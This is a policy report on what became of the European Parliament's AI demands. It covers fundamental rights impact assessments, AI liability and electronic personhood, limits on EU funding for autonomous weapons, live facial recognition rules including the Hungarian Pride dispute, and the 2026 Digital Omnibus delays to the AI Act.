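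A trial run might find that the software wrongly flags single parents three times as often as other claimants. Parliament's Article 29a would have required the office either to draw up a detailed plan to fix this or to leave the software switched off. Article 27 lets the office record the problem, describe its complaints procedure and start using the software.

Other laws might still stop it. The result could amount to unlawful discrimination, and the office's DPIA might lead to the same conclusion. Article 26(5) of the Act also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it presents a risk, which can include one to fundamental rights. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained a similar rule. However, Article 26(5) concerns a system in use and depends on a technical definition of risk, so an office that wanted to go ahead would have more room to argue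 than under Article 29a.

### Two assessments of one system

The welfare office will usually have to carry out a DPIA as well, since it handles sensitive information about claimants. The two assessments overlap, but a DPIA is required when an organisation processes personal data in a risky way, and a FRIA when certain organisations use high-risk AI. In principle, a DPIA also considers all the rights that the processing might affect, but *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by EDRi and eight other groups, says that most organisations concentrate on data security.

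In the example, a DPIA would be a natural place to ask who can see the claimants' bank statements and how long the office keeps them. It might miss the harm a slow review does to someone whose claim was correct, because the office's process causes the delay, which could happen even if the office protected the data perfectly. A FRIA ought to catch this harm, since it starts with a description of that process.

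Parliament wanted deployers to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) together with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and publish the DPIA as an addendum. The 2024 Act dropped the addendum and provided that the FRIA should "complement" an existing DPIA. The Digital Omnibus postponed the FRIA duty to December 2027 and rewrote Article 27(4). Under the new text, where a DPIA already meets one of the FRIA obligations, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the FRIA.

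EDRi welcomed the survival of the FRIA, which it says industry had pressed legislators to remove or replace. But it fears that deployers will claim their DPIA covers everything and skip the rest. The wording doesn't allow that. A deployer may use cross-references "when conducting" a FRIA, so it must still produce one and fill in whatever the DPIA leaves out. The greater risk is in enforcement, because an overworked official who receives a form full of references to the DPIA may not check whether the DPIA answers the questions.

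### Waiting for the form

Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire that makes the assessment simpler, "including through an automated tool". *Proposing PaFRIA*, written when the duty was still due to apply in August 2026, noted that no such template existed. In June 2026, EDRi still described it as forthcoming. The Omnibus now requires the template to allow cross-references to a data protection impact assessment.

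Researchers and campaigners have offered their own versions in the meantime. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out the main elements of a model template. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire intended mainly for public authorities. *Proposing PaFRIA* tries to restore some of what the trilogue removed by involving affected people in the process.

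*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) looks for information that software could carry over from a data protection impact assessment to a fundamental rights impact assessment. It notes that the Act does not explain what a description of the deployer's processes should include, or when a person counts as affected. The welfare office could reasonably list only claimants as affected, or also their children, landlords and creditors. Without an official answer, two offices using the same software could file very different assessments and both believe they had complied.

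### Will it be more than paperwork?

The FRIA duty does not apply yet, so nobody can say how well it works. The best available evidence comes from DPIAs, compulsory for risky data processing since 2018. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) is based on interviews with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, 19 of whom worked in Europe. The interviews took place between February and April 2025, averaged about an hour, and covered how the professionals carry out assessments and what they expected from the AI Act.

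The findings support those who expect FRIAs to become a box-ticking exercise. Organisations often improvised their DPIAs and seldom followed an established method. Interviewees thought the process neglected the interests of the people whose data was involved. They discussed building FRIAs on DPIAs, and some saw promise in a single assessment covering everything, but they also worried about "assessment fatigue".

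The study has limits as evidence about FRIAs. The researchers found participants through their professional contacts and those contacts' recommendations, so the sample does not represent the profession. They interviewed people who carry out, advise on or check assessments, but not the people the assessments are supposed to protect. The interviews cannot show how often a DPIA led an organisation to change or abandon a system. Wairimu and colleagues cite a review that found contradictory results on how privacy assessments work in practice, so earlier research does not settle this either.

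Article 27 gives sceptics more reasons for doubt. The market surveillance authority does not have to approve an assessment, or even reply to it. As adopted in 2024, the Act lists Article 26 but not Article 27 among the deployer obligations whose breach carries its standard fines, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA depends on national law.

Defenders of FRIAs accept much of this criticism but want to keep the duty. EDRi and ECNL argue that the risk of empty paperwork is a reason to improve the guidance and involve affected people. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls Article 27 "a useful institutional model" despite its narrow scope. It recommends that organisations keep tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints after a system's launch, and give regulators, workers and affected communities enough information to test the safeguards. Most of this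 goes beyond what Article 27 requires.

Even a mediocre assessment may be useful as evidence. If the welfare office writes that its software may wrongly flag single parents and then ignores their complaints, it will struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen the problem. This also gives the office a reason to write as little as possible, so the design of the template matters. Every office will answer yes if asked only whether it has considered discrimination. If it must report how often the system wrongly flags each group, an authority can check the figure against later complaints.

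## What happened to the demands on liability, robot personality and autonomous weapons?

Three of Parliament's best-known ideas about AI are not in the AI Act. In 2017, Parliament raised the possibility of making advanced robots legal persons. In 2018, it called for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In 2020, it asked for a law that would make the operators of high-risk AI pay for the harm it caused, even if they had done nothing wrong. None became law as Parliament worded it, so a count that looked only at the AI Act would overstate Parliament's success. Other EU laws do include parts of its demands on weapons and liability.

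### Electronic persons

The robotics resolution of February 2017, steered by the Luxembourg Socialist Mady Delvaux, dealt at length with who should pay when a robot hurts someone. Courts usually look for a person who made a mistake. Members feared that this approach would fail with robots that learn from experience, because it might be impossible to trace the harmful behaviour to a decision by the maker or owner.

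In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions", including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for companies that paid into the fund. Its last example was a special legal status "in the long run", which would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

A legal person is anything, such as a company, that can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. An electronic person would have needed its own money, presumably from the fund or an insurer, to pay victims who won in court.

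Parliament's demand on rights for robots was weak. It only asked the Commission to study the idea, though some press reports suggested that it wanted such rights. In paragraph 56, it stated that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing legal personality for robots, arguing that the idea overestimated what even the best robots could do. They also rejected three legal models for the new status. If robots were persons in the way humans are, they would acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity or to pay. If they were persons in the way companies are, humans would still have to represent and direct them. If the law treated them like a trust, a human trustee would remain ultimately responsible.

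The argument about human rights is the least convincing, since the law already treats companies as persons without giving them all human rights. The other two arguments are harder to answer. If a human has to fund and direct the robot anyway, the victim could sue that human, and making the robot the defendant would mainly help its owner limit the loss.

An expert group advising the Commission concluded in November 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons or bodies could be held responsible for the harm. The European Parliament took the same view in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Paragraph 7 states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", since harm is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them, and that any change in the law should start by making this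 clear.

The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and by October 2020 nobody in Parliament's majority was asking for it. Parliament's position had shifted partly because the 2019 elections brought in new Members, not only because existing Members changed their minds.

### Treating the operator like a car owner

The European Parliament answered the 2017 question differently in its 2020 resolution on liability, adopted on the same day as the model law on AI ethics. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, according to Parliament's summary, and came with a complete draft regulation. Under the draft, whoever controls the risk of an AI system and benefits from using it would be liable for it, much as a car owner is. A firm that continuously supplies the data and technical support would also be liable, unless product liability law already covered it. Parliament called both "operators".

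Operators of high-risk AI would be strictly liable, meaning that the victim would not have to prove fault. An operator could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful or by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. The only general defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event outside anyone's control. Operators would also have to carry insurance.

In return, the draft capped their liability at €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to a financial loss. The caps applied per incident, not per victim. If a driverless bus had injured 20 people equally badly, each would have received at most €100,000.

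For all other AI, the court would presume the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. If a hacker caused the harm and could not be found or could not pay, the operator would pay instead.

Parliament wanted an annex to list every system subject to strict liability but left it blank, so we can't know which systems it would have covered. It defined high risk as a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". A recital contrasts strangers on a public square with patients who have agreed to an operation, so the list would probably have included delivery drones but perhaps not surgical robots. The AI Act's high-risk list is based on a different idea, since it includes recruitment software,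 which doesn't harm people at random in a public place.

### The Commission's weaker version

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive without strict liability or compulsory insurance. It had considered both but decided to wait, promising to look at them again five years after the directive took effect in national law. Parliament had insisted on a regulation, but the Commission chose a directive, which each country has to turn into its own legislation.

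The proposal would have made it easier to sue under national rules that require proof of fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* describes its two main tools: a court could order a company to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation. A victim who had shown that a company broke a relevant duty would then not have to show how that breach led the AI to do what it did, which is difficult when nobody can see inside the system. But the victim still had to prove a breach, so the proposal had already replaced Parliament's main demand with a weaker one before negotiations began.

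Little happened for two years. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had also been rapporteur for the 2020 resolution, led Parliament's work on the file. In July 2024 he was worried about overlaps with the new product liability rules but saw enough "loopholes" in them to carry on, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that on 21 January 2025 he set out a timetable for adopting the directive by February 2026, and that a six-week consultation opened on 3 February. Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal.

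### "No foreseeable agreement"

The Commission's reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". This was a forecast, since the governments had not yet seriously tried to agree. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that talks in the Council were still preliminary and that Poland, which then chaired it, wanted to continue them.

The forecast may well have been right, partly because Parliament was divided too. In 2020 it had asked almost unanimously for strict liability, but its internal market committee now considered even this weaker directive "premature and unnecessary" and called on the legal affairs committee, which was responsible for the file, to propose rejecting it.

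Some observers looked outside the EU institutions for an explanation of the withdrawal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) mentions US Vice President JD Vance's criticism of the EU's approach to regulation at the AI summit in Paris, but adds that the directive's prospects were already poor. Vance spoke on the day the Commission published its programme, so the speech itself probably came too late to affect the decision, although the Commission would have known the US government's views.

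Voss opposed the withdrawal, and ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that critics called it a "strategic mistake". Parliament could not prevent it. The Commission's near-monopoly on proposing laws includes the power to withdraw a proposal, provided it gives reasons and the Council has not yet acted. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach.

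The 2022 proposal formally kept von der Leyen's promise to answer such requests with a legislative act, but a proposal helps Parliament only if the Commission does not withdraw it.

### What product liability law covers

Another of Parliament's 2020 requests was more successful. In paragraph 8 of the resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to revise the Product Liability Directive, a 1985 law that makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of fault. Members wanted to know whether software counted as a product, and they wanted "producer" to include developers, programmers and service providers. They also asked the Commission to consider reversing the burden of proof in clearly defined cases.

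The EU adopted a revised directive in October 2024. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the software's developer liable as a manufacturer. Victims must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The burden of proof therefore shifts in some cases but is not generally reversed. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover only products put on the market after that date.

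The Commission was already reviewing the 1985 directive when Parliament voted, and had raised the question of software in a February 2020 report. As with much of the model law on ethics, Parliament was asking for something already under way.

*The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, by the law firm Reed Smith, argues that the updated directive and ordinary civil liability should be enough. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system treats unfairly, who would have found it easier to sue under the withdrawn proposal.

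### One broken hip

Suppose a delivery robot fails to detect a pedestrian on a pavement and breaks her hip. Her medical costs and lost earnings total €60,000. A delivery company runs the robot, and another firm made it. The delivery company had not installed the latest software update, though the manufacturer's instructions required it. Nobody knows whether the update would have prevented the accident.

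| Law | Whom she sues | What she has to prove | How she might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2020 draft, if the robot is on the high-risk list | Delivery company | The robot injured her | Force majeure, or the accident was entirely her own fault |
| Parliament's 2020 draft, if it is not | Delivery company | The robot injured her | The company proves it took proper care, which is difficult without the update |
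| AI Liability Directive, as proposed in 2022 | Delivery company | The company was at fault, for example by not installing the update | The company shows that the update would have made no difference |
| Product Liability Directive, 2024 | Manufacturer | The robot was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect |

The missing update matters most under the 2022 proposal, which would have let the court presume that the lack of an update caused the accident unless the company proved otherwise. Under ordinary fault rules, the pedestrian would have to prove this herself, which she can't do.

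If the company had installed every update and the robot was as safe as anyone could expect, only Parliament's draft would have entitled her to compensation, and only if the robot had been added to the list that Parliament left blank. Without such a law, the result depends on the country. French law already makes people liable without fault for things in their keeping, which would probably include the robot. In a country that requires proof of fault, she would have to cover the cost of her hip injury herself.

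The 2024 directive can be better for some victims than Parliament's draft because it has no cap on compensation. The 20 passengers on the driverless bus could recover their full losses from the manufacturer if they could prove a defect.

### A ban that the EU could not pass

The demand on weapons was older and stronger. In February 2014, 534 Members voted for a resolution calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). In September 2018, Parliament repeated the call by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes such weapons as systems that select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control over either step. They range from missiles that choose their own targets to machines that learn whom, when and where to fight.

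Parliament wanted the governments to adopt a common EU position before an international meeting that November and to work towards negotiations on a legally binding treaty. It did not ask the Commission to propose a law, because the EU Treaties rule out legislative acts in foreign and security policy. Governments usually have to agree unanimously in this field and Parliament is only consulted, so a single government could usually block a position that 566 MEPs had supported.

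EU governments held several positions, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots listed at the time. Austria wanted a treaty. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which Germany saw as a first step and France as the final one. The Netherlands saw no need for new international law, and Ireland thought it "premature" to negotiate any. The day before the vote, the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, presented Parliament with a set of EU principles that a government could accept while still opposing a ban. The European External Action Service's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* lists them: humans must decide on the use of lethal force and remain accountable for it, and a United Nations (UN) convention on conventional weapons is the right place to discuss regulation.

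Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a recital states that international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. Parliament did not try to remove this exclusion in 2023.

### No EU money for killer robots

Parliament did have power over the EU budget, which pays for joint weapons research and development through the European Defence Fund. In the 2018 resolution, members recalled a restriction they had supported in an earlier defence programme and said they were willing to take a similar position on the Fund. In *The European Defence Fund*, Turek (2024) traces the wording of the resulting clause.

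The Commission's proposal had mentioned lethal autonomous weapons only in a recital, which made funding for them subject to developments in international law. Parliament added a binding exclusion for those without meaningful human control over "the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". Its 2018 resolution had defined such weapons in almost exactly these words. This is one of the clearest textual matches between an AI resolution and a legislative amendment, but the idea predates the resolution, since the earlier programme already contained a restriction.

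The final clause, Article 10(6) of the regulation as published by EUR-Lex, is narrower in three ways:

- It excludes weapons without "the possibility for" meaningful human control. A developer could argue that a weapon qualifies for funding if an operator can step in, even if operators seldom do. Parliament had asked governments to ensure human control "including during deployment", in the words quoted by Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*.
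- It applies only to "strikes against humans". A system that destroys other drones on its own is eligible. Whether an attack on a tank with a crew inside counts as a strike against humans is unclear.
- It allows funding for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

Governments can still develop any of these weapons with their own money. Even so, Turek calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 governments voted for it in 2021, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Applicants for funding must also explain which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and how humans will keep control.

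The Greens/EFA group, which had sponsored the 2018 resolution, disliked the rest of the fund and called the exclusion "the only glimmer of hope" in it. Parliament's position passed by 328 votes to 231, a much smaller margin than the resolution's, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Fund 2021–2027*. The exclusion may also be temporary, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) would repeal the regulation that contains it. The exclusion would then last only if the new fund's rules included it too.

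### Geneva, eight years later

The autonomous weapons treaty that Parliament wanted does not exist. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the UN convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The conference chair, Julien Thöni, described this as agreeing to start drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block any result.

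Parliament asked for negotiations on a binding treaty and got talks that might produce one. Some EU governments have also moved towards its position. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among seven countries that proposed launching negotiations before the Geneva meeting. In 2018, Ireland still thought this premature, and Belgium's government was ignoring its own parliament's calls for a treaty. The European Parliament may have influenced them, but so may national politics, campaigners and the spread of autonomous weapons in wars.

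### Three kinds of failure

The table separates the demands that these resolutions contained, since some of them did better than others.

| Parliament's demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consider electronic personality (2017) | Dropped, and rejected by Parliament itself |
| Strict liability for operators of high-risk AI (2020) | Dropped after a weaker proposal |
| Compulsory insurance for them (2020) | Dropped |
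| Product liability rules fit for software (2020) | Kept |
| Reversed burden of proof in defined cases (2020) | Narrowed |
| Binding international ban on autonomous weapons (2018) | Not achieved; talks due to run until 2028 |
| No EU defence funding for such weapons (2018) | Narrowed |

Parliament no longer wanted electronic personality for robots by the time anyone could have legislated on it, so this hardly counts as a defeat. By contrast, Parliament supported a ban on autonomous weapons for years, with large majorities, but neither it nor the EU had the power to impose one.

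Strict liability is the most instructive of the three demands because the EU clearly could have adopted it. The EU had imposed strict liability on producers since 1985. Open opposition was also fairly mild, as no government had publicly vetoed the 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive and the Council had barely discussed it. But no one needed it for another purpose. Governments, by contrast, accepted a clause on autonomous weapons to get a defence fund they wanted, and product liability law needed updating for reasons that went well beyond AI. The AI Liability Directive's only purpose was to answer the demand for AI liability rules, so once the Commission decided that it wanted fewer rules, it could withdraw the directive without giving up anything else.

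## What did later amendments and national implementation do to the surviving rules?

The prohibitions took effect on time in February 2025, but most of the other demands that survived the negotiations do not yet bind anyone. An amendment that came into force in July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, postponed those duties but repealed few of them. National governments also had choices to make, above all about live remote biometric identification (RBI), and the first serious dispute over the ban came from Hungary within weeks of it taking effect.

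### No national law, no live searches

Most of the AI Act applies in the same way in every member state, but each state can choose whether to allow the exceptions to the ban on live RBI by police. In its guidelines on the prohibitions, the European Commission confirms that police in a country with no law on the subject may not use live RBI for any of the three permitted purposes, even to find a kidnapped child.

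A government that wants to use the exceptions must specify in its law which purposes and crimes they cover. The Commission will publish each law it receives, but publication does not mean approval. It warns that national courts might refuse to enforce a law if the government failed to notify the Commission of it.

Under the guidelines, the body that authorises a search must be independent of the police force that wants to use the system. The Commission suggests that a judge or prosecutor who supervises the investigation may not be independent enough, so countries where investigating judges direct police work might have to give the task to someone else.

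Police who use live RBI under an exception must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because the article on live RBI separately requires one. The general duty to carry out FRIAs has not started, but the Commission still expects police to follow the rules for these assessments. Live RBI is the only use of AI for which a FRIA is already compulsory.

The Commission considers it a breach to use cameras capable of facial recognition for a forbidden search, but not to install them. A city can therefore buy and mount such cameras years before its national parliament debates whether police may turn on the facial recognition.

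### What governments have done

Live facial recognition in public had never been explicitly legal in any EU country, according to EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024). EDRi encouraged campaigners to keep the AI Act's exceptions out of national law and saw strong signs of support for this in Austria and Germany. It also noted that a country may go further than the Act and forbid live remote biometric identification (RBI) by private users, or the use of RBI on recordings.

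According to an article on Verfassungsblog, Italy and the Netherlands had no special law on how police may use biometric data and had only copied the general rule from the EU's data protection law for police. That would not be enough to use the AI Act's exceptions, which require a national law that names the purposes and crimes and sets out an authorisation procedure.

A government that does nothing leaves its police with a complete ban on live use, so delay makes the rule stricter here, whereas it usually weakens an EU law. Campaigners in a country that has not legislated only have to prevent a new law, which is normally easier than getting one passed.

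This ban does not cover private users, but national regulators and courts have stopped some of them under data protection law. The Commission's guidelines mention a Dutch supermarket that wanted to catch shoplifters, football clubs in France and Spain, and two French schools that tested facial recognition at their gates. The court in the schools' case found the trial neither necessary nor proportionate, since the schools could have used badges. These decisions achieve part of what Parliament wanted when it voted to ban live RBI for everyone, but each depends on its facts, and a shop with a better reason or a stricter system might win.

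Governments also had until 2 August 2025 to appoint authorities to supervise the market. Enough governments were late that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

### Hungary and the banned marches

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the prohibitions began to apply, Hungary's parliament voted to let the authorities ban Pride marches and identify people who attended them anyway. The governing party, Fidesz, had proposed the changes as part of a child protection law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. The American digital rights group EFF notes that parliament passed them without public consultation.

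Attending a banned march became an infraction, a minor offence below the level of a crime, punishable by a large fine. The new rules on facial recognition extended beyond Pride to minor offences in general. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* gives the example of jaywalking.

The technology was not new to the Hungarian police. EDRi's *Legal analysis* lists a 2016 police order on a register of facial images and a system for analysing them. The 2025 law let police use the technology to look for many more people, and campaigners complained that the law added no technical or procedural safeguards.

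If the police identify marchers live, it is hard to see how the law could comply with the AI Act. Attending a march is not among the 16 kinds of crime for which police may use live RBI to search for a suspect, and it does not carry a prison sentence of four years. A national law cannot add to the list. According to the Commission's guidelines, police may not use live RBI even to identify a shoplifter.

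Hungary could argue that the ban does not apply to infractions, because it covers only "law enforcement", which the Act defines mainly in terms of criminal offences. Several civil liberties groups rejected this argument in a letter to the Commission, quoted in Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. They have the better case, because the definition also includes protecting public security, and the Commission mentions police measures at demonstrations as an example. It would also be strange if police had more freedom to scan a crowd for minor infractions than for crimes.

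Two people who had negotiated the Act for Parliament agreed with the campaigners. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead Members, said using live surveillance at Pride was "clearly falling under the AI Act's prohibitions", according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Laura Caroli, who had worked for him on the Act, told the news site Euractiv that Article 5 no longer allowed police to use facial recognition in this way.

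### Live, or after the event?

The Commission was more cautious. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality depended on whether the police used the software in real time or afterwards. This was legally correct, and it gave the Hungarian government a way to defend using the software.

The Act does not say how many minutes separate a live search from a later one. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat the delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. If police photograph a marcher and learn her name while she is still walking, the search is live, even if the software took half an hour. Running the same photograph through the system the following week would count as a later search.

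Whether the Hungarian law broke the ban therefore depended in practice on how fast the system worked. Police relied on a facial recognition system run by the national forensic institute. Campaigners asked the Commission's AI Office to find out how police could connect to it directly, how long this took and what part the institute's experts played. EDRi concluded that the law allowed searches close enough to real time to break the ban.

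In its guidelines, the Commission gives an example of a later search that it says the AI Act does not prohibit. Police want to identify someone who organised a street protest without notifying the authorities, which is an offence in that country. They compare faces in street camera recordings with photographs on social media. The Commission had approved the guidelines only six weeks before the vote in Budapest, so a Hungarian official looking for a lawful way to identify marchers could have found one there.

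It is unclear from this example whether such a search would be legal. Benifei argued that using facial recognition at the march would breach EU data protection law, whatever the AI Act allowed. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, had also found that the child protection law on which the bans were based violated EU law.

The Act's rules on recordings might also have helped, because Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime. Under this rule, a government would struggle to defend searching an entire march for people who had committed a minor offence, especially if it insisted that the offence was not a crime. But the rule was not due to apply until August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed it. The first dispute was mainly about the distinction between live and later searches, which Parliament had tried to make less important in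 2023.

Civil society groups asked the Commission to seek interim measures and to open infringement proceedings, which can end with the Court of Justice ordering a country to change its law. The Commission said it would examine the law. EFF later criticised the Commission for not yet responding to the request for interim measures.

The Budapest march went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, and the police announced afterwards that they would not fine people for attending. That decision removed the most obvious opportunity for a court to decide when a search stops counting as live. The law may still have achieved some of its purpose by keeping away people who feared a camera might recognise them, an effect that figures on fines don't measure.

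### Who enforces the prohibitions?

There is little enforcement to report. The dispute over Hungary produced letters, legal opinions and a promise to examine the law, but no fine. Analysts had found no announced action over social scoring. In June 2026, the Commission published an annual review, described in a Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026). The review focuses on whether the lists of prohibited and high-risk practices need changing rather than on who has broken the rules.

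The timetable explains some of this. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025, but penalties did not apply and countries did not have to appoint a market surveillance authority until August. Hungary passed its law in between. Anyone challenging it then could write to the Commission or ask a court to apply the ban, but might have had no AI authority to complain to. The formal right to complain to one, in Article 85, began to apply only on 2 August 2026.

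The penalties are also a weaker deterrent for the police than for companies. The Act's highest fines apply to breaches of Article 5, but each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A government that passes a law in breach of the ban could also exempt its police from the fine. In a case like Hungary's, enforcement depends much more on the Commission and the courts than on the national authority.

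The Digital Omnibus centralises part of a system of supervision that the Future of Privacy Forum calls "highly fragmented and decentralized". The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority that suspected such a platform of unlawfully scoring its users would have to refer the case to the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will act. Cases about police and courts mostly stay with national authorities.

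The prohibitions may be working even without fines, because a ban can discourage companies from building a product, and companies don't announce products they decided not to build. It is equally possible that some banned systems are running unnoticed. Too few authorities have been operating for long enough to tell which is more common.

### How the Digital Omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk duties were due to begin. It wanted the duties to start once technical standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Companies would have had to prepare without knowing exactly when the duties would start. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and made the Commission's latest dates the actual start dates.

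Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, and its negotiators reached a deal with the Council in May. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish Member from the European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led the talks for Parliament. When it announced the deal, Parliament explained that both institutions intended to finish before 2 August because the existing rules would otherwise apply. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July.

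The Omnibus kept the existing prohibitions and added one on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause. However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that cover the larger part of the demands traced in this report.

| Surviving rule | Applies from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on live RBI by police, social scoring, face scraping and some crime prediction | 2 February 2025 | None |
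| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Whistleblower protection and the right to complain | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Human oversight, accuracy, documentation and bias checks for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| The same duties for AI built into products | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| High-risk duties for AI that helps judges | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
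| Authorisation for police searches of recordings | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| FRIA, except for live RBI | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |

The Omnibus delayed registration indirectly. It postponed the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems, but not the part with the article that requires public authorities to register them. For now, no system is legally high-risk, so there is nothing to register. The right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems has no effect for the same reason.

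Until December 2027, a city can therefore introduce software that flags suspicious benefit claims without doing the AI Act's assessment of its effects on people's rights or listing it in the public register. Data protection and discrimination law still apply.

### Systems that are already in use

Many high-risk systems will not have to comply by the new dates. Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for public authorities but has no end date for private companies.

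The exemption was in the original Act, but it covered systems from before August 2026. The Omnibus moved this cut-off when it delayed the duties, so every stand-alone system launched in the extra 16 months is also exempt. A recital adds that the exemption covers later copies of the same model. If a company first sells its credit scoring software in November 2027, a bank that buys the same software in 2031 can apparently use it without a FRIA, provided the design has not changed.

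How much the exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies now update software and replace AI models so often that few products from 2027 are likely to be on sale unaltered in 2031. But the exemption gives companies a reason to call their updates minor. Simple scoring systems, which can seriously harm the people they score, may also change much less than chatbots.

The 2030 deadline for public bodies did not change. A welfare office that installs its software before December 2027 may have until August 2030 to complete its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), nearly nine years after Parliament asked for such assessments. A police force with an older system for searching recordings could argue that it has the same extra time to meet the authorisation requirement. The 2021 resolution called for an assessment before police put any AI system into use, so one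 completed three years afterwards loses much of its purpose, even if its contents are exactly what Parliament voted for.

### Which duties were cut?

The amendment delayed and shortened some duties. But the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) kept its scope and its six items, and public authorities will still have to register their systems on the same terms.

The Commission had proposed going further by dropping a registration requirement. A provider whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid the main duties if it decides that the system poses no significant risk, but it must register that decision. The law firm Freshfields reports that this requirement survived the negotiations, with less paperwork for providers.

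The entry remains, but the Omnibus deleted two items from the form: the summary of the provider's grounds for thinking its system is not high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is available. A journalist will be able to see that a company exempted its recruitment software and which legal condition it relied on, but not why the company believed the condition was met. The provider must still write down its reasons, and authorities can ask for them.

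Some other changes affect demands that Parliament had made since 2020:

- **Training.** Organisations had been required since February 2025 to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. Now they need only take measures to support such knowledge, with no guaranteed level. This is a cut to a duty that was already in force.
- **Bias.** More organisations may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check their systems for bias. The amendment states that this does not oblige them to check.
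- **Machinery.** The Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to AI in machines such as industrial robots. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028.
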